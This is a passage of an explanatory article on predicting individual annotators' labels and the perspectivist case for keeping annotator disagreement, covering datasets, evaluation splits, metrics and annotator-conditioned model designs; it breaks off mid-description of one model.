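# Predicting the judgements of new annotators, and the case for modelling individual disagreement

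## What does it mean to predict one annotator's label?

Annotators label items for a dataset. They read a comment, an email or a conversation with a chatbot and record whether they find it offensive, polite or safe. A machine-learning model then learns from their labels to judge items that nobody has labelled. Chatbot developers also train their systems on human ratings of this kind.

Annotators often disagree. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but on subjective questions two attentive people can understand a comment equally well and still differ over whether it is offensive. Researchers in natural language processing have mostly dealt with this by merging each item's labels into one. A smaller body of work keeps the labels separate and trains annotator-conditioned models, which predict a label from the item and information about the annotator. The hard question is whether these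 models work for people whose labels were not in the training data, a group that includes nearly everyone who will ever use a chatbot or a moderated website.

### One comment, five opinions

Suppose five people rate the comment "Only an idiot would vote for her" from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (extremely offensive). Ana, Ben and Carla give it a 1, Dev gives it a 4 and Ema gives it a 5.

Aggregation means reducing these five ratings to one. The majority vote is 1, which discards the fact that two of the five people took serious offence and makes the comment look the same in the dataset as one that all five rated 1. The mean is 2.4, which reflects that someone objected but describes no one's opinion, since nobody chose a 2 or a 3. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 also average 2.4, so the mean can be the same for a comment that splits people and one that everybody finds slightly rude.

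Some datasets instead publish the label distribution, which here is 60% for a rating of 1, 20% for a 4 and 20% for a 5. This preserves the disagreement but not who gave which rating. If twenty comments each received a single 5, a reader can't tell from the distributions whether Ema gave all twenty or twenty different people gave one each.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels match the labels individual annotators gave. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In a sentiment dataset, agreement was very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede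 that some of these people may have labelled badly, but they make up about a third of the annotators in each dataset, which is a lot to dismiss.

### Items, annotators and labels

To keep the individual labels, researchers store the data as triples of an item *x*, an annotator *a* and a label *y*. The comment above becomes five triples with the same *x*: (comment, Ana, 1), (comment, Ben, 1) and so on up to (comment, Ema, 5). Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, treat every triple as a separate training example and look for the model parameters θ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible:

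$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, a_i; \theta)$$

Here *E* is the number of labels in the data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) is the probability that annotator *a* gives item *x* the label *y*.

Without *a* as an input, the model estimates *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the item alone. It is trained on the same comment five times with conflicting ratings, so the best it can do is match their distribution, with probability 0.6 on a rating of 1 and 0.2 each on 4 and 5. If it has to give a single rating, it predicts 1 for everybody, which is right for Ana, Ben and Carla and wrong for Dev and Ema. More training can't fix this, because nothing in the input distinguishes Ema from Ana.

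A model of *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) can separate them. It usually receives *a* as an annotator ID, an arbitrary code. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes the code in the text that the model reads, as in "unique identifier 72". The code carries no information about Ema and is useful only because it appears with her other labels in the training data. A new annotator's code does not appear there.

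That is why many researchers have hoped to use attributes, the recorded facts about a person such as age, gender, race and education. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, write *z* for an annotator's full profile of attributes, and a model can estimate *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Even if the model has never seen Ema, it may have seen other annotators with her profile. But it makes the same prediction for everyone with the same profile on a given item. Ana and Ema labelled this item differently, so if both are white women of 42 with college degrees, the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

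The information that a dataset's creators publish determines which of these models anyone can build. Majority votes or label distributions support only *P*(*y* | *x*). Anonymous individual labels also support *P*(*y* | *x*, *a*) if each annotator has a single, unique code throughout the dataset. *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) requires the annotators' attributes as well.

### Known people and new people

Now suppose there are four comments. A researcher trains a model on the labels that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev gave to the first three and holds back all the other labels for testing.

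| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ema (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | training | training | training | training | new annotator |
| Comment 2 | training | training | training | training | new annotator |
| Comment 3 | training | training | training | training | new annotator |
| Comment 4 (new) | new item | new item | new item | new item | both new |

An instance split tests the model on the bottom row under the four known annotators, where only the items are new. An annotator split tests it on Ema, a new annotator. The comments she labels may already have labels from other people in the training data, as in the top three cells of her column, or they may be new as well. The bottom right cell, where both the comment and the annotator are new, is the hardest case. It is also the usual case for a deployed system, which has to predict how people who have labelled nothing would judge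 text that nobody has labelled.

A model can score high on the instance split without being able to predict Ema's ratings. Suppose Ben gives almost every comment a 1 and Dev gives almost every comment a 4. A model that ignores the comments and repeats each person's most frequent rating will predict both of them well on comment 4. It can't do this for Ema because it has no ratings from her to repeat. Deng and colleagues include this rule among their baselines.

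Predicting the top three cells of Ema's column correctly doesn't show that a model can predict the corner cell either. For comment 1, for example, a model can memorise the other four annotators' ratings and predict that Ema will give the most common one, which will often be right. Comment 4 has no ratings to memorise, so the model has to work out both what the comment is like and what Ema is like.

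The names of these tests are easy to confuse. Deng and colleagues' "annotation split" keeps the same annotators in training and test, which is nearly the opposite of an annotator split.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this research. Their grids look very different from the tidy one above because most annotators see only a small fraction of the items.

| Data | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Share of grid filled |
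|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, safety | 350 conversations | 104 | 104 | 100% |
| DICES-990, safety | 990 conversations | 173 | 60–70 | about 40% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 8.7 | 3.3% |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| D3CODE, offensiveness | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | at least 24 | under 1% |
| Sentiment | 14,071 texts | 1,481 | 4.2 | 0.3% |

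Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected the safety ratings in *DICES Dataset*, which cover conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the smaller of the two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated every conversation. The researchers then removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built POPQUORN with annotators who match the US population in sex, age and race. Two of its four tasks are relevant here, including rating offensiveness, and both use a scale from 1 to 5. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of 40 English comments each, also on a five-point scale, and to fill in a questionnaire about their moral values.

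Later researchers credit the sentiment data to *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which tested sentiment software for bias against old age. The labels in the data run from very negative to very positive, and the ten most common profiles all belong to white people aged 50 or over.

Two of the collections deliberately favour contested material. Pei and Jurgens drew most of their Reddit comments from the middle of an existing offensiveness scale because they guessed that an annotator's background matters most in borderline cases. Davani and colleagues took half of their comments from a sample centred on the point where earlier annotators had been most divided. Disagreement is therefore probably more common in these data than in ordinary comments.

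Orlikowski and colleagues ran both kinds of split on DICES-350, the two POPQUORN tasks, the sentiment data and a set of tweets rated for intimacy. For offensiveness, their instance split uses 1,050 comments for training and 300 others for testing, and all 262 annotators appear in both sets. Their annotator split uses 183 people for training and 53 others for testing, and all 1,500 comments have labels in the training data.

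The other tasks follow the same pattern. Even for sentiment, where the grid is emptiest, at most 80 of the 9,017 test texts lack a training label from somebody else. So this annotator split tests new people almost entirely on texts that also appear in training. The number of new people can also be small. The DICES-350 test set holds 8,750 ratings, but they come from only 25 people.

### The bar to clear

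A model can predict Ema's labels quite well without using any information about Ema. Most people agree that "thanks, that helped" is not offensive, and a model that has learned this will predict nearly everyone's label correctly. A good score therefore does not show that an annotator-conditioned model has learned anything about annotators.

The content-only baseline is the same model with the same training, except that it receives only the item and so predicts the same label for everyone. The annotator-conditioned model's gain over this baseline measures how much the information about people adds. On a hate-speech dataset in the study by Deng and colleagues, the best annotator-conditioned version of one of the six language models they tried predicted 76.7% of individual labels correctly, compared with 75.1% from the text alone. Information about annotators therefore added only 1.6 points,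 and this was for known annotators.

The baseline must go through the same training as the model it is compared with, or the comparison misleads. Orlikowski and colleagues also tried zero-shot prompting, in which they described a person to an off-the-shelf chat model and asked for that person's rating without training the model on the task. Their trained content-only model beat it on most tasks. Anyone who compared a trained model that receives attributes with an untrained one would therefore credit the attributes with a gain that came from the training. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by also running every model, prompted or trained, with only the post as input.

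There is also an upper limit on how accurately a model can predict one annotator's labels. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of this research by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues which found that annotators respond inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Even a model given every stable fact about Ema would therefore get some of her labels wrong.

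### Scoring when some labels are rare

Accuracy, the share of labels that a model predicts correctly, is a poor measure when one label dominates. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the ratings are "safe", 33% are "unsafe" and 6% are "unsure". A model that always answers "safe" would be just over 60% accurate without having learned anything about the conversations or the annotators.

Now take a model that makes a real attempt and happens to have the same accuracy:

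| Annotator's label | Predicted safe | Predicted unsafe | Predicted unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | **41** | 17 | 3 | 61 |
| Unsafe | 13 | **18** | 2 | 33 |
| Unsure | 2 | 2 | **2** | 6 |
| Total | 56 | 37 | 7 | 100 |

The F1 score of a label combines precision (how many of the model's "unsafe" predictions were right) with recall (how many of the annotators' "unsafe" labels it found). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as twice the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of the label's row total and column total:

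- safe: 2 × 41 / (61 + 56) = 0.70
- unsafe: 2 × 18 / (33 + 37) = 0.51
- unsure: 2 × 2 / (6 + 7) = 0.31

Macro-F1 is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, 0.51. The model that always answers "safe" gets an F1 of 2 × 61 / (61 + 100) = 0.76 for "safe" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.25. Orlikowski and colleagues use macro-F1 because they regard every label as equally important, and a model can raise its score by finding the less common ones.

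One drawback of macro-F1 is that it ignores the order of a five-point scale, so if Ema chose 5, predicting 4 is as wrong as predicting 1. The score also depends heavily on a few labels. If the model above had correctly predicted one more of the six "unsure" ratings instead of predicting "safe", its accuracy would have risen by one point and its macro-F1 by about four. A small difference between two models can easily be due to chance, so Orlikowski and colleagues trained each version in their main experiments 30 times from different random starting points and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval.

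## Why keep annotators' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote?

Predicting Ema's 5 is only worth the trouble if the 5 means something. If she misread the comment or clicked at random, a majority vote does well to discard it. Perspectivism is the view that such labels often do mean something. On this view people can legitimately label a subjective item differently, and researchers should keep those differences in their data, models and evaluation. The view combines three claims:

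1. Some disagreement is stable and meaningful. Ema would give the comment about the same rating next week, and whatever made her rate it so high also affects how she rates similar comments.
2. Datasets should keep each annotator's labels.
3. Models should predict each annotator's labels.

Papers often treat these claims as one, but a reader can accept one without accepting the next. A company that enforces a written policy can grant that its annotators have stable opinions and still have no use for those opinions. A researcher can keep every label to check whose views a model reflects, and then train a model that gives a single answer.

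Predicting individual judgements also requires that the model have a way to learn what a particular person would say, and that someone benefit from getting different answers for different people. A website that either shows a comment to everyone or deletes it can use Ema's predicted judgement only as one vote among many.

### The argument against a single right answer

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the assumption that every item has one correct label. They had crowd workers read medical sentences and choose the relation each one expresses between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". According to one sentence, antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The workers disagreed about whether this sentence expresses the relation "antibiotics treat typhus". A careful reader who wonders why the shortage mattered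 will say yes, while an equally careful but more literal reader will say no. The workers all agreed about a sentence that simply calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is useful information about how clear a sentence is.

They turned this into a score. Adding up the workers' choices gives a list of votes *v*, with one entry for each possible relation. The score of relation *r* is the cosine between this list and a list with a single vote for *r*:

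$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

A sentence's clarity is its highest score. If 13 workers all choose the same relation, the clarity is 1. If 12 workers split 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 over five relations, the clarity is 4/√34, or about 0.69. Aroyo and Welty train their system on the scores and give unclear sentences less weight.

This is a good argument for collecting many labels per item. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of votes stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence. The argument does not extend to predicting individuals, because summing the votes discards who cast them. Aroyo and Welty use a worker's own record only to catch bad workers.

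*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) extended the argument to the whole process of building a model. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all hold. Her term "human label variation" covers labels that differ for a plausible reason, such as an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion or several correct answers. It excludes errors such as slips of attention. She accepts a single label where people nearly all agree, as on whether an image contains a bird. However, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites annotators who disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

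Plank also found that most papers introducing a method for learning from disagreement still score it against a single label per item. A model could perfectly predict the 60/20/20 split on the comment about voting and get no more credit than one that predicts everyone would choose 1. She urges dataset creators to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

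The name "perspectivism" comes with a useful distinction. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call an approach weak if researchers gather many people's judgements of each item and then reduce them to one label. Even a meeting where experts discuss a case until they settle on an answer qualifies. In the strong form, researchers keep all the labels through training or evaluation. (Xu and Jurgens credit a 2023 version of this work, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, with making perspectivism a formal position in natural language processing.)

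Weak perspectivism requires little. One of the weak methods that Basile and colleagues list is to collect at least 12 labels per item, keep the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discard the item, which would remove the comments that divide people.

Strong perspectivism supports keeping individual labels, but it doesn't require predicting how each annotator would label an item. The simplest strong method that Basile and colleagues describe is to copy each item once for every label it received. Without annotator IDs, a model trained this way makes the same prediction for every annotator.

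One of the two reasons Basile and colleagues give for keeping individual labels is that the majority can be wrong, especially on hard questions where the real experts are outnumbered. They cite medical studies in which agreement between specialists (kappa) was only 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia (restricted blood flow) from brain recordings. A patient either has ischaemia or doesn't, so the individual labels are valuable here because they may help to find the right answer. Low agreement alone is therefore poor evidence that several answers are legitimate.

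Their other reason is moral. A model that learns the majority's labels presents the majority's opinion as objective advice, and minority views disappear. This argument applies best to questions like whether something is offensive. They also describe an earlier paper by Basile, *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It*, which grouped the annotators of a hate-speech dataset by how similarly they labelled. The groups gave clues to the annotators' social backgrounds that majority labels could not have provided.

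### Who gets outvoted

Prabhakaran and colleagues found that majority labels match many annotators' judgements poorly, and they also tested whether the match is worse for some groups than others. In the sentiment data, the average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. There was no significant difference between men and women, or among moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38).

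The racial gap of 0.05 in agreement with the majority is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation is about 0.26. Many Black annotators must therefore agree with the majority more than the average White annotator does. The result still supports keeping individual labels, because merging them would hide even a large gap of this kind. It gives much weaker support for predicting an individual's judgements from their race.

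Majority votes can also contradict each other. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that different people usually label different items. Suppose two comments contain the same insult, and three annotators label the first while three others label the second. The first comment may be labelled harmless and the second offensive, even though all six people applied their own standards consistently. A model trained on the majority labels then has to learn from contradictory examples.

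To avoid this, Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator separately, then took a majority vote of the predictions. On seven tasks, this predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, so it could help a moderator decide what to review by hand. This is the most direct argument so far for predicting individuals, and it is purely practical, since a developer could adopt the method without believing that minority views should influence the result. The method relies on known annotators, 18 in one dataset and 82 in the other.

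### Do people's beliefs show up in their ratings?

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether people's beliefs explain differences in their ratings. They had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearwords, and five contained swearwords aimed at no group. The last five had no anti-Black content or swearwords but were written in African American English, a group of dialects that people and software often mistake for abuse. The participants then filled in questionnaires about seven attitudes. One questionnaire was a standard scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

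For the anti-Black posts, the correlations between people's attitudes and their average ratings were as follows:

| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
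| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average racism ratings. Participants' race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for White participants, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

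Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but they rated the posts with swearwords as more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). People with traditional values showed the same pattern. Because the differences depended on what was in the post, they can't be explained by some people simply using higher numbers than others.

However, the largest correlations probably overstate how much a questionnaire can explain. One of the posts was "Where is white history month?", and people who score high on a scale of racial resentment are likely to agree with it and so unlikely to call it racist. The scale and the rating therefore partly measure the same opinion.

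In a second study, set up more like an ordinary dataset, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and conservatives were more likely to see racism in posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues had also expected White annotators to rate those posts as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no such difference in either study.

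Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On the anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held stronger racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of everyone else. The difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call this part of the study a pilot. If the difference holds up, a system that gives each post a single score for all readers can favour one group's views without anyone having chosen to favour that group.

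### How much disagreement is just error?

Some disagreement is noise, since annotators sometimes contradict themselves and a few rush through the work. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. But nobody has a dependable way to sort individual labels into the two. Plank wrote in 2022 that researchers had largely overlooked this problem, and Basile and colleagues were unsure when such sorting is possible at all.

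The traditional check on an annotator is whether they agree with the others, which assumes that the others are right. Fleisig and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose ratings are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but isn't necessarily prejudiced. If a comment attacks the annotator's own group and the annotator knows what a phrase in it means, the average rating may be the one that reflects prejudice.

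Even Aroyo and Welty's method can't always separate honest disagreement from poor work. They set aside the least clear sentences, then flag workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. The rule protects a minority of like-minded people, but it would flag someone whose honest view nobody else shares, just as it would a spammer.

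Fleisig and colleagues recommend comparing annotators with themselves instead, by checking whether they label the same thing the same way twice. Annotation tasks can also include a few items whose answer nobody could reasonably dispute. These checks catch people who click at random, but not someone who has misunderstood the instructions and is consistently wrong. Fleisig and colleagues mention image labellers in Venezuela whose supposed errors arose because some of the Spanish words covered slightly different sets of objects from the English ones. Such differences are stable but don't reflect the labellers' values.

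The best recent evidence of stability comes from Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. In their data, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote an explanation for each judgement. Agreement between pairs was modest, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often.

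Chen and colleagues asked whether a classifier could identify the annotator from a label and its explanation. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers *e* (an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together) and did the same for the pair of sentences, giving *c*. Explanations of the same item resemble each other whoever writes them, so the researchers removed the part of *e* that points in the same direction as *c*:

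$$e' = e - (e \cdot c)\,c$$

Here *e* and *c* both have length 1, and the result is also rescaled to length 1. The researchers trained the classifier on 250 items and tested it on 250 others. It identified the right person from a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they averaged 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging helps because the subject matter differs from item to item and largely cancels out, while the person's habits remain. The same pattern was stronger in data on paraphrases, which also came from four annotators.

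These annotators have stable habits, but they may be partly habits of writing. One of the four wrote the longest explanations, and another used "I" and words like "might" the most. A classifier can recognise someone by such quirks without being able to predict that person's next label. The study also involved only a few people, all of whom were in the training data.

Chen and colleagues then tried to make language models imitate each annotator. Giving a model 50 of the person's annotations in its prompt, or a written summary of them, produced unstable results. Training a separate version of the model on each person's annotations worked better, and also training it to prefer that person's response to another annotator's response to the same item improved the results further. All of these methods require existing annotations from the person being imitated.

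### Some tasks need one standard

A social media company that removes hate speech has to apply the same policy to everyone. If its annotators disagree about a post, at least one of them has probably misapplied the policy, or the policy is unclear. Keeping both labels as legitimate perspectives would be a mistake.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, dataset creators ask people for their own opinions, as a survey does. In prescriptive annotation, they ask people to apply a standard set out in written guidelines. Neither is better in general, but creators should choose one on purpose. Röttger and colleagues think most have chosen neither, and that their datasets don't reflect a useful range of opinions or a consistent rule.

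To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
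| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | the same question as the prescriptive group | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

This experiment also suggests that error doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been about equally able and conscientious. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement in the descriptive group, guidelines could hardly have raised kappa to 0.78. People were probably using different standards and could drop them when given a common one, though the experiment can't rule out that long guidelines also made people read more carefully. The control group shows that a short definition isn't enough to replace people's own standards. They seem to fill the gaps with their own opinions, so disagreement in a dataset with brief instructions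 may reflect real differences even if its creators wanted a single standard.

Aroyo and Welty, by contrast, think that detailed guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because annotators end up choosing labels they don't believe. In one dataset, the rules treat geographical relations as permanent. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital therefore counts as placing her in the capital, though on a natural reading she has left it. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can be high even when annotators are following a bad rule.

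Röttger and colleagues would accept that agreement between annotators doesn't make a label true, but they argue that written guidelines make the standard public, so other people can criticise it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further and proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each item. If two annotators disagree, a researcher could then see whether they applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

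Individual labels are therefore useful even in prescriptive annotation, for finding bad guidelines and careless annotators. But there's little point in predicting each annotator's labels, since the dataset's creators tried to exclude personal opinions.

Many real tasks fall between the two. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which people might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". It is much harder to say which labels are reasonable for hate speech. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In an experiment they describe, some annotators judged whether an outfit had certain features, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that forbade those features. People were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features. Annotators who label comments without knowing whether a "yes" will get them deleted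 have to guess, and those who guess differently can appear to have different values.

### Some views may be harmful to learn

Sap and colleagues' results pose a problem for perspectivism. The ratings of people with racist beliefs meet the perspectivist's test because they are systematic and reflect what those people think, but a model that learns to predict these ratings accurately also learns to overlook racism.

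In *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) argue that defining hate speech is a political act, because it settles which groups deserve protection and which speech to punish. They want researchers to state openly what values a model reflects and whom it should protect. Their argument gives a reason not to treat all annotators alike. If a model is meant to protect Black users, people who resent those users have a weak claim to shape it.

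A majority vote doesn't solve this problem, because it counts the same people's labels and then hides them. Agreement doesn't make a label neutral either. Fortuna and colleagues point out that if three annotators agree that cats are better than dogs, this only shows what those three prefer. With individual labels and some information about the annotators, a developer can leave certain ratings out or give more weight to the people a comment attacks, and others can check the decision. Researchers also need the objectionable ratings to study them, as Sap and colleagues did.

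So the objection is a good argument against predicting everybody's labels and acting on the predictions, but a weak reason to discard the labels. Someone still has to decide whose views count, and perspectivism offers no rule for doing so. Fleisig and colleagues complain that researchers usually leave the limits of acceptable disagreement unstated. They don't think personalisation avoids the issue, since a chatbot that adapts to each user could end up supporting misinformation the user already believes.

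### Perspectivists make assumptions too

Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism, which gives their other criticisms more weight. They think researchers have relied too heavily on demographics to explain why people disagree, a question later sections discuss. They also worry that annotators from small minorities give up time and privacy when asked for ever more labels and personal details, and may get nothing in return.

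Their remedy is for dataset creators to decide, before labelling begins, whose judgement they need. A medical question needs the judgement of doctors, for example, while the rules of an online community concern all its members. In their view, lived experience is also a kind of expertise, so the people a comment attacks might be the experts on whether it is hateful. Anyone who takes a simple majority vote has already made such a decision by giving each annotator equal weight.

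They also point out that some disagreements can be resolved without choosing a side. Suppose one annotator prefers a chatbot response because it isn't discriminatory, and another prefers a different response because it's concise. A model could predict both preferences correctly, but the developer would still have to choose which annotator to satisfy. A third response that is concise and not discriminatory might satisfy both. To find it, the developer has to know why the annotators disagreed, which can't be learned from their labels alone.

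The debate was still going on in 2026, when Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed work from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences and criticised the single-truth approach for treating disagreement as technical noise. Xu and Jurgens, who reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement, see researchers moving towards models of label distributions and of the relationships between annotators. But they find that researchers studying fairness mostly describe how results differ between groups without saying which differences are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues noticed much the same gap two years earlier.

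Evidence that annotators disagree in stable ways doesn't show that a system can predict its users' individual judgements in practice, because most users never labelled its training data. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) argue in *PERSEVAL* that a developer can't infer such a user's preferences without either some facts about the person or a few of the person's own labels.

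## How do models take the annotator into account?

Most annotator-conditioned models identify people by an annotator ID. The designs differ in where the ID enters the model and in how much of the model is specific to one person. These choices affect how well a model predicts known annotators and determine what it computes for someone like Ema, whose ID was not in its training data.

Nearly all the designs start with an encoder, a language model that converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Studies up to 2024 mostly used BERT, which Google released in 2018, or closely related models. These models are tiny by present standards, so the comparisons between designs matter more than the absolute scores, which are out of date.

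### A separate output layer for each annotator

An ordinary classifier has one output layer, or head, which turns the text's vector into a probability for each label. Davani and colleagues gave each annotator a separate head. The encoder computes a vector *h*(*x*) of 768 numbers for the text, and the head of annotator *a* computes

$$P(y \mid x, a) = \text{softmax}(W_a\, h(x) + b_a)$$

Here *W*<sub>a</sub> and *b*<sub>a</sub> are numbers specific to this annotator, and softmax rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Each training label adjusts the shared encoder and the head for the annotator who gave it. Ana's head therefore learns only from Ana's labels, but it uses the shared encoder's description of the text, which everyone's labels have improved.

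Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. They compared it with training a complete BERT model for each annotator and with using a single output layer that had one yes-or-no output per annotator. All three methods predicted every annotator's label and then took a majority vote.

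| Model | F1 on majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not measured | 20.5 |
| Complete model per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One output per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| One head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Separate heads improved the prediction of the majority label by 2.2 points and added almost no time. Complete models did worst on that measure, probably because each learned only from the posts its own annotator had labelled. But Davani and colleagues didn't score the majority-label model against individual labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the heads helped to predict those labels.

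The results were weaker on emotion labels from 82 annotators, where the heads outperformed the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. In the training data, some annotators had never marked a particular emotion as present, so their heads had no positive examples to learn from. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads outperformed the majority-label model on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

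The model has no *W* or *b* for a new annotator such as Ema, so it can't compute her label. A developer can combine the predictions of all the existing heads, but this gives the same result for every new annotator.

In *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Tavernor, El-Tawil and Mower Provost (2024) did this with recordings of speech. They trained heads for 1,434 annotators, who had rated how positive and how excited the speakers sounded. Then they pooled the heads' predictions for three other datasets with unknown annotators. On all three, these pooled predictions matched the spread of people's ratings better than a model trained to predict the spread directly. On the largest, the distance between the predicted and real distributions fell from 0.60 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match. The heads had learned something about how much people vary, but pooling them doesn't give a separate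 prediction for each new annotator.

### Two vectors for each annotator

Separate heads need many labels from each person. On a five-point scale, even the simplest head has 768 weights and one constant for each rating, or 3,845 parameters in total, but the average annotator in the sentiment data gave about 40 labels. A model can use fewer parameters per annotator by sharing the whole classifier and giving each annotator only a vector.

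Deng and colleagues use two vectors. The annotator vector *u*<sub>a</sub> starts out random, and each of the person's training labels adjusts it. The other vector, *n*<sub>a</sub>, summarises the labels this person gave elsewhere. To compute it, the model learns a vector ℓ for each possible label. When it trains on item *i*, it averages the vectors of the labels that the annotator gave to all other training items:

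$$n_a = \frac{1}{|K_a| - 1} \sum_{k \in K_a,\; k \neq i} \ell_{y_k}$$

*K*<sub>a</sub> is the set of training items that annotator *a* labelled, and |*K*<sub>a</sub>| is their number. The average leaves out item *i* because its label is the answer the model has to predict. For a test item, the model averages over all the person's training labels:

$$n_a = \frac{1}{|K_a|} \sum_{k \in K_a} \ell_{y_k}$$

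Suppose Dev rated ten training comments and gave eight 4s, one 3 and one 5. His average is 0.1ℓ<sub>3</sub> + 0.8ℓ<sub>4</sub> + 0.1ℓ<sub>5</sub>. Anyone who gave the ratings in the same proportions gets the same vector, even if Dev gave his 5 to a racist joke and the other person gave it to a swearword. So *n*<sub>a</sub> reflects how often someone gives each rating, but not which comments offend them. Anything the model learns about what offends a particular person has to go into *u*<sub>a</sub>.

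The model then computes how much each vector should count for the text at hand. It averages the text's word vectors into a single vector *s* and calculates two weights:

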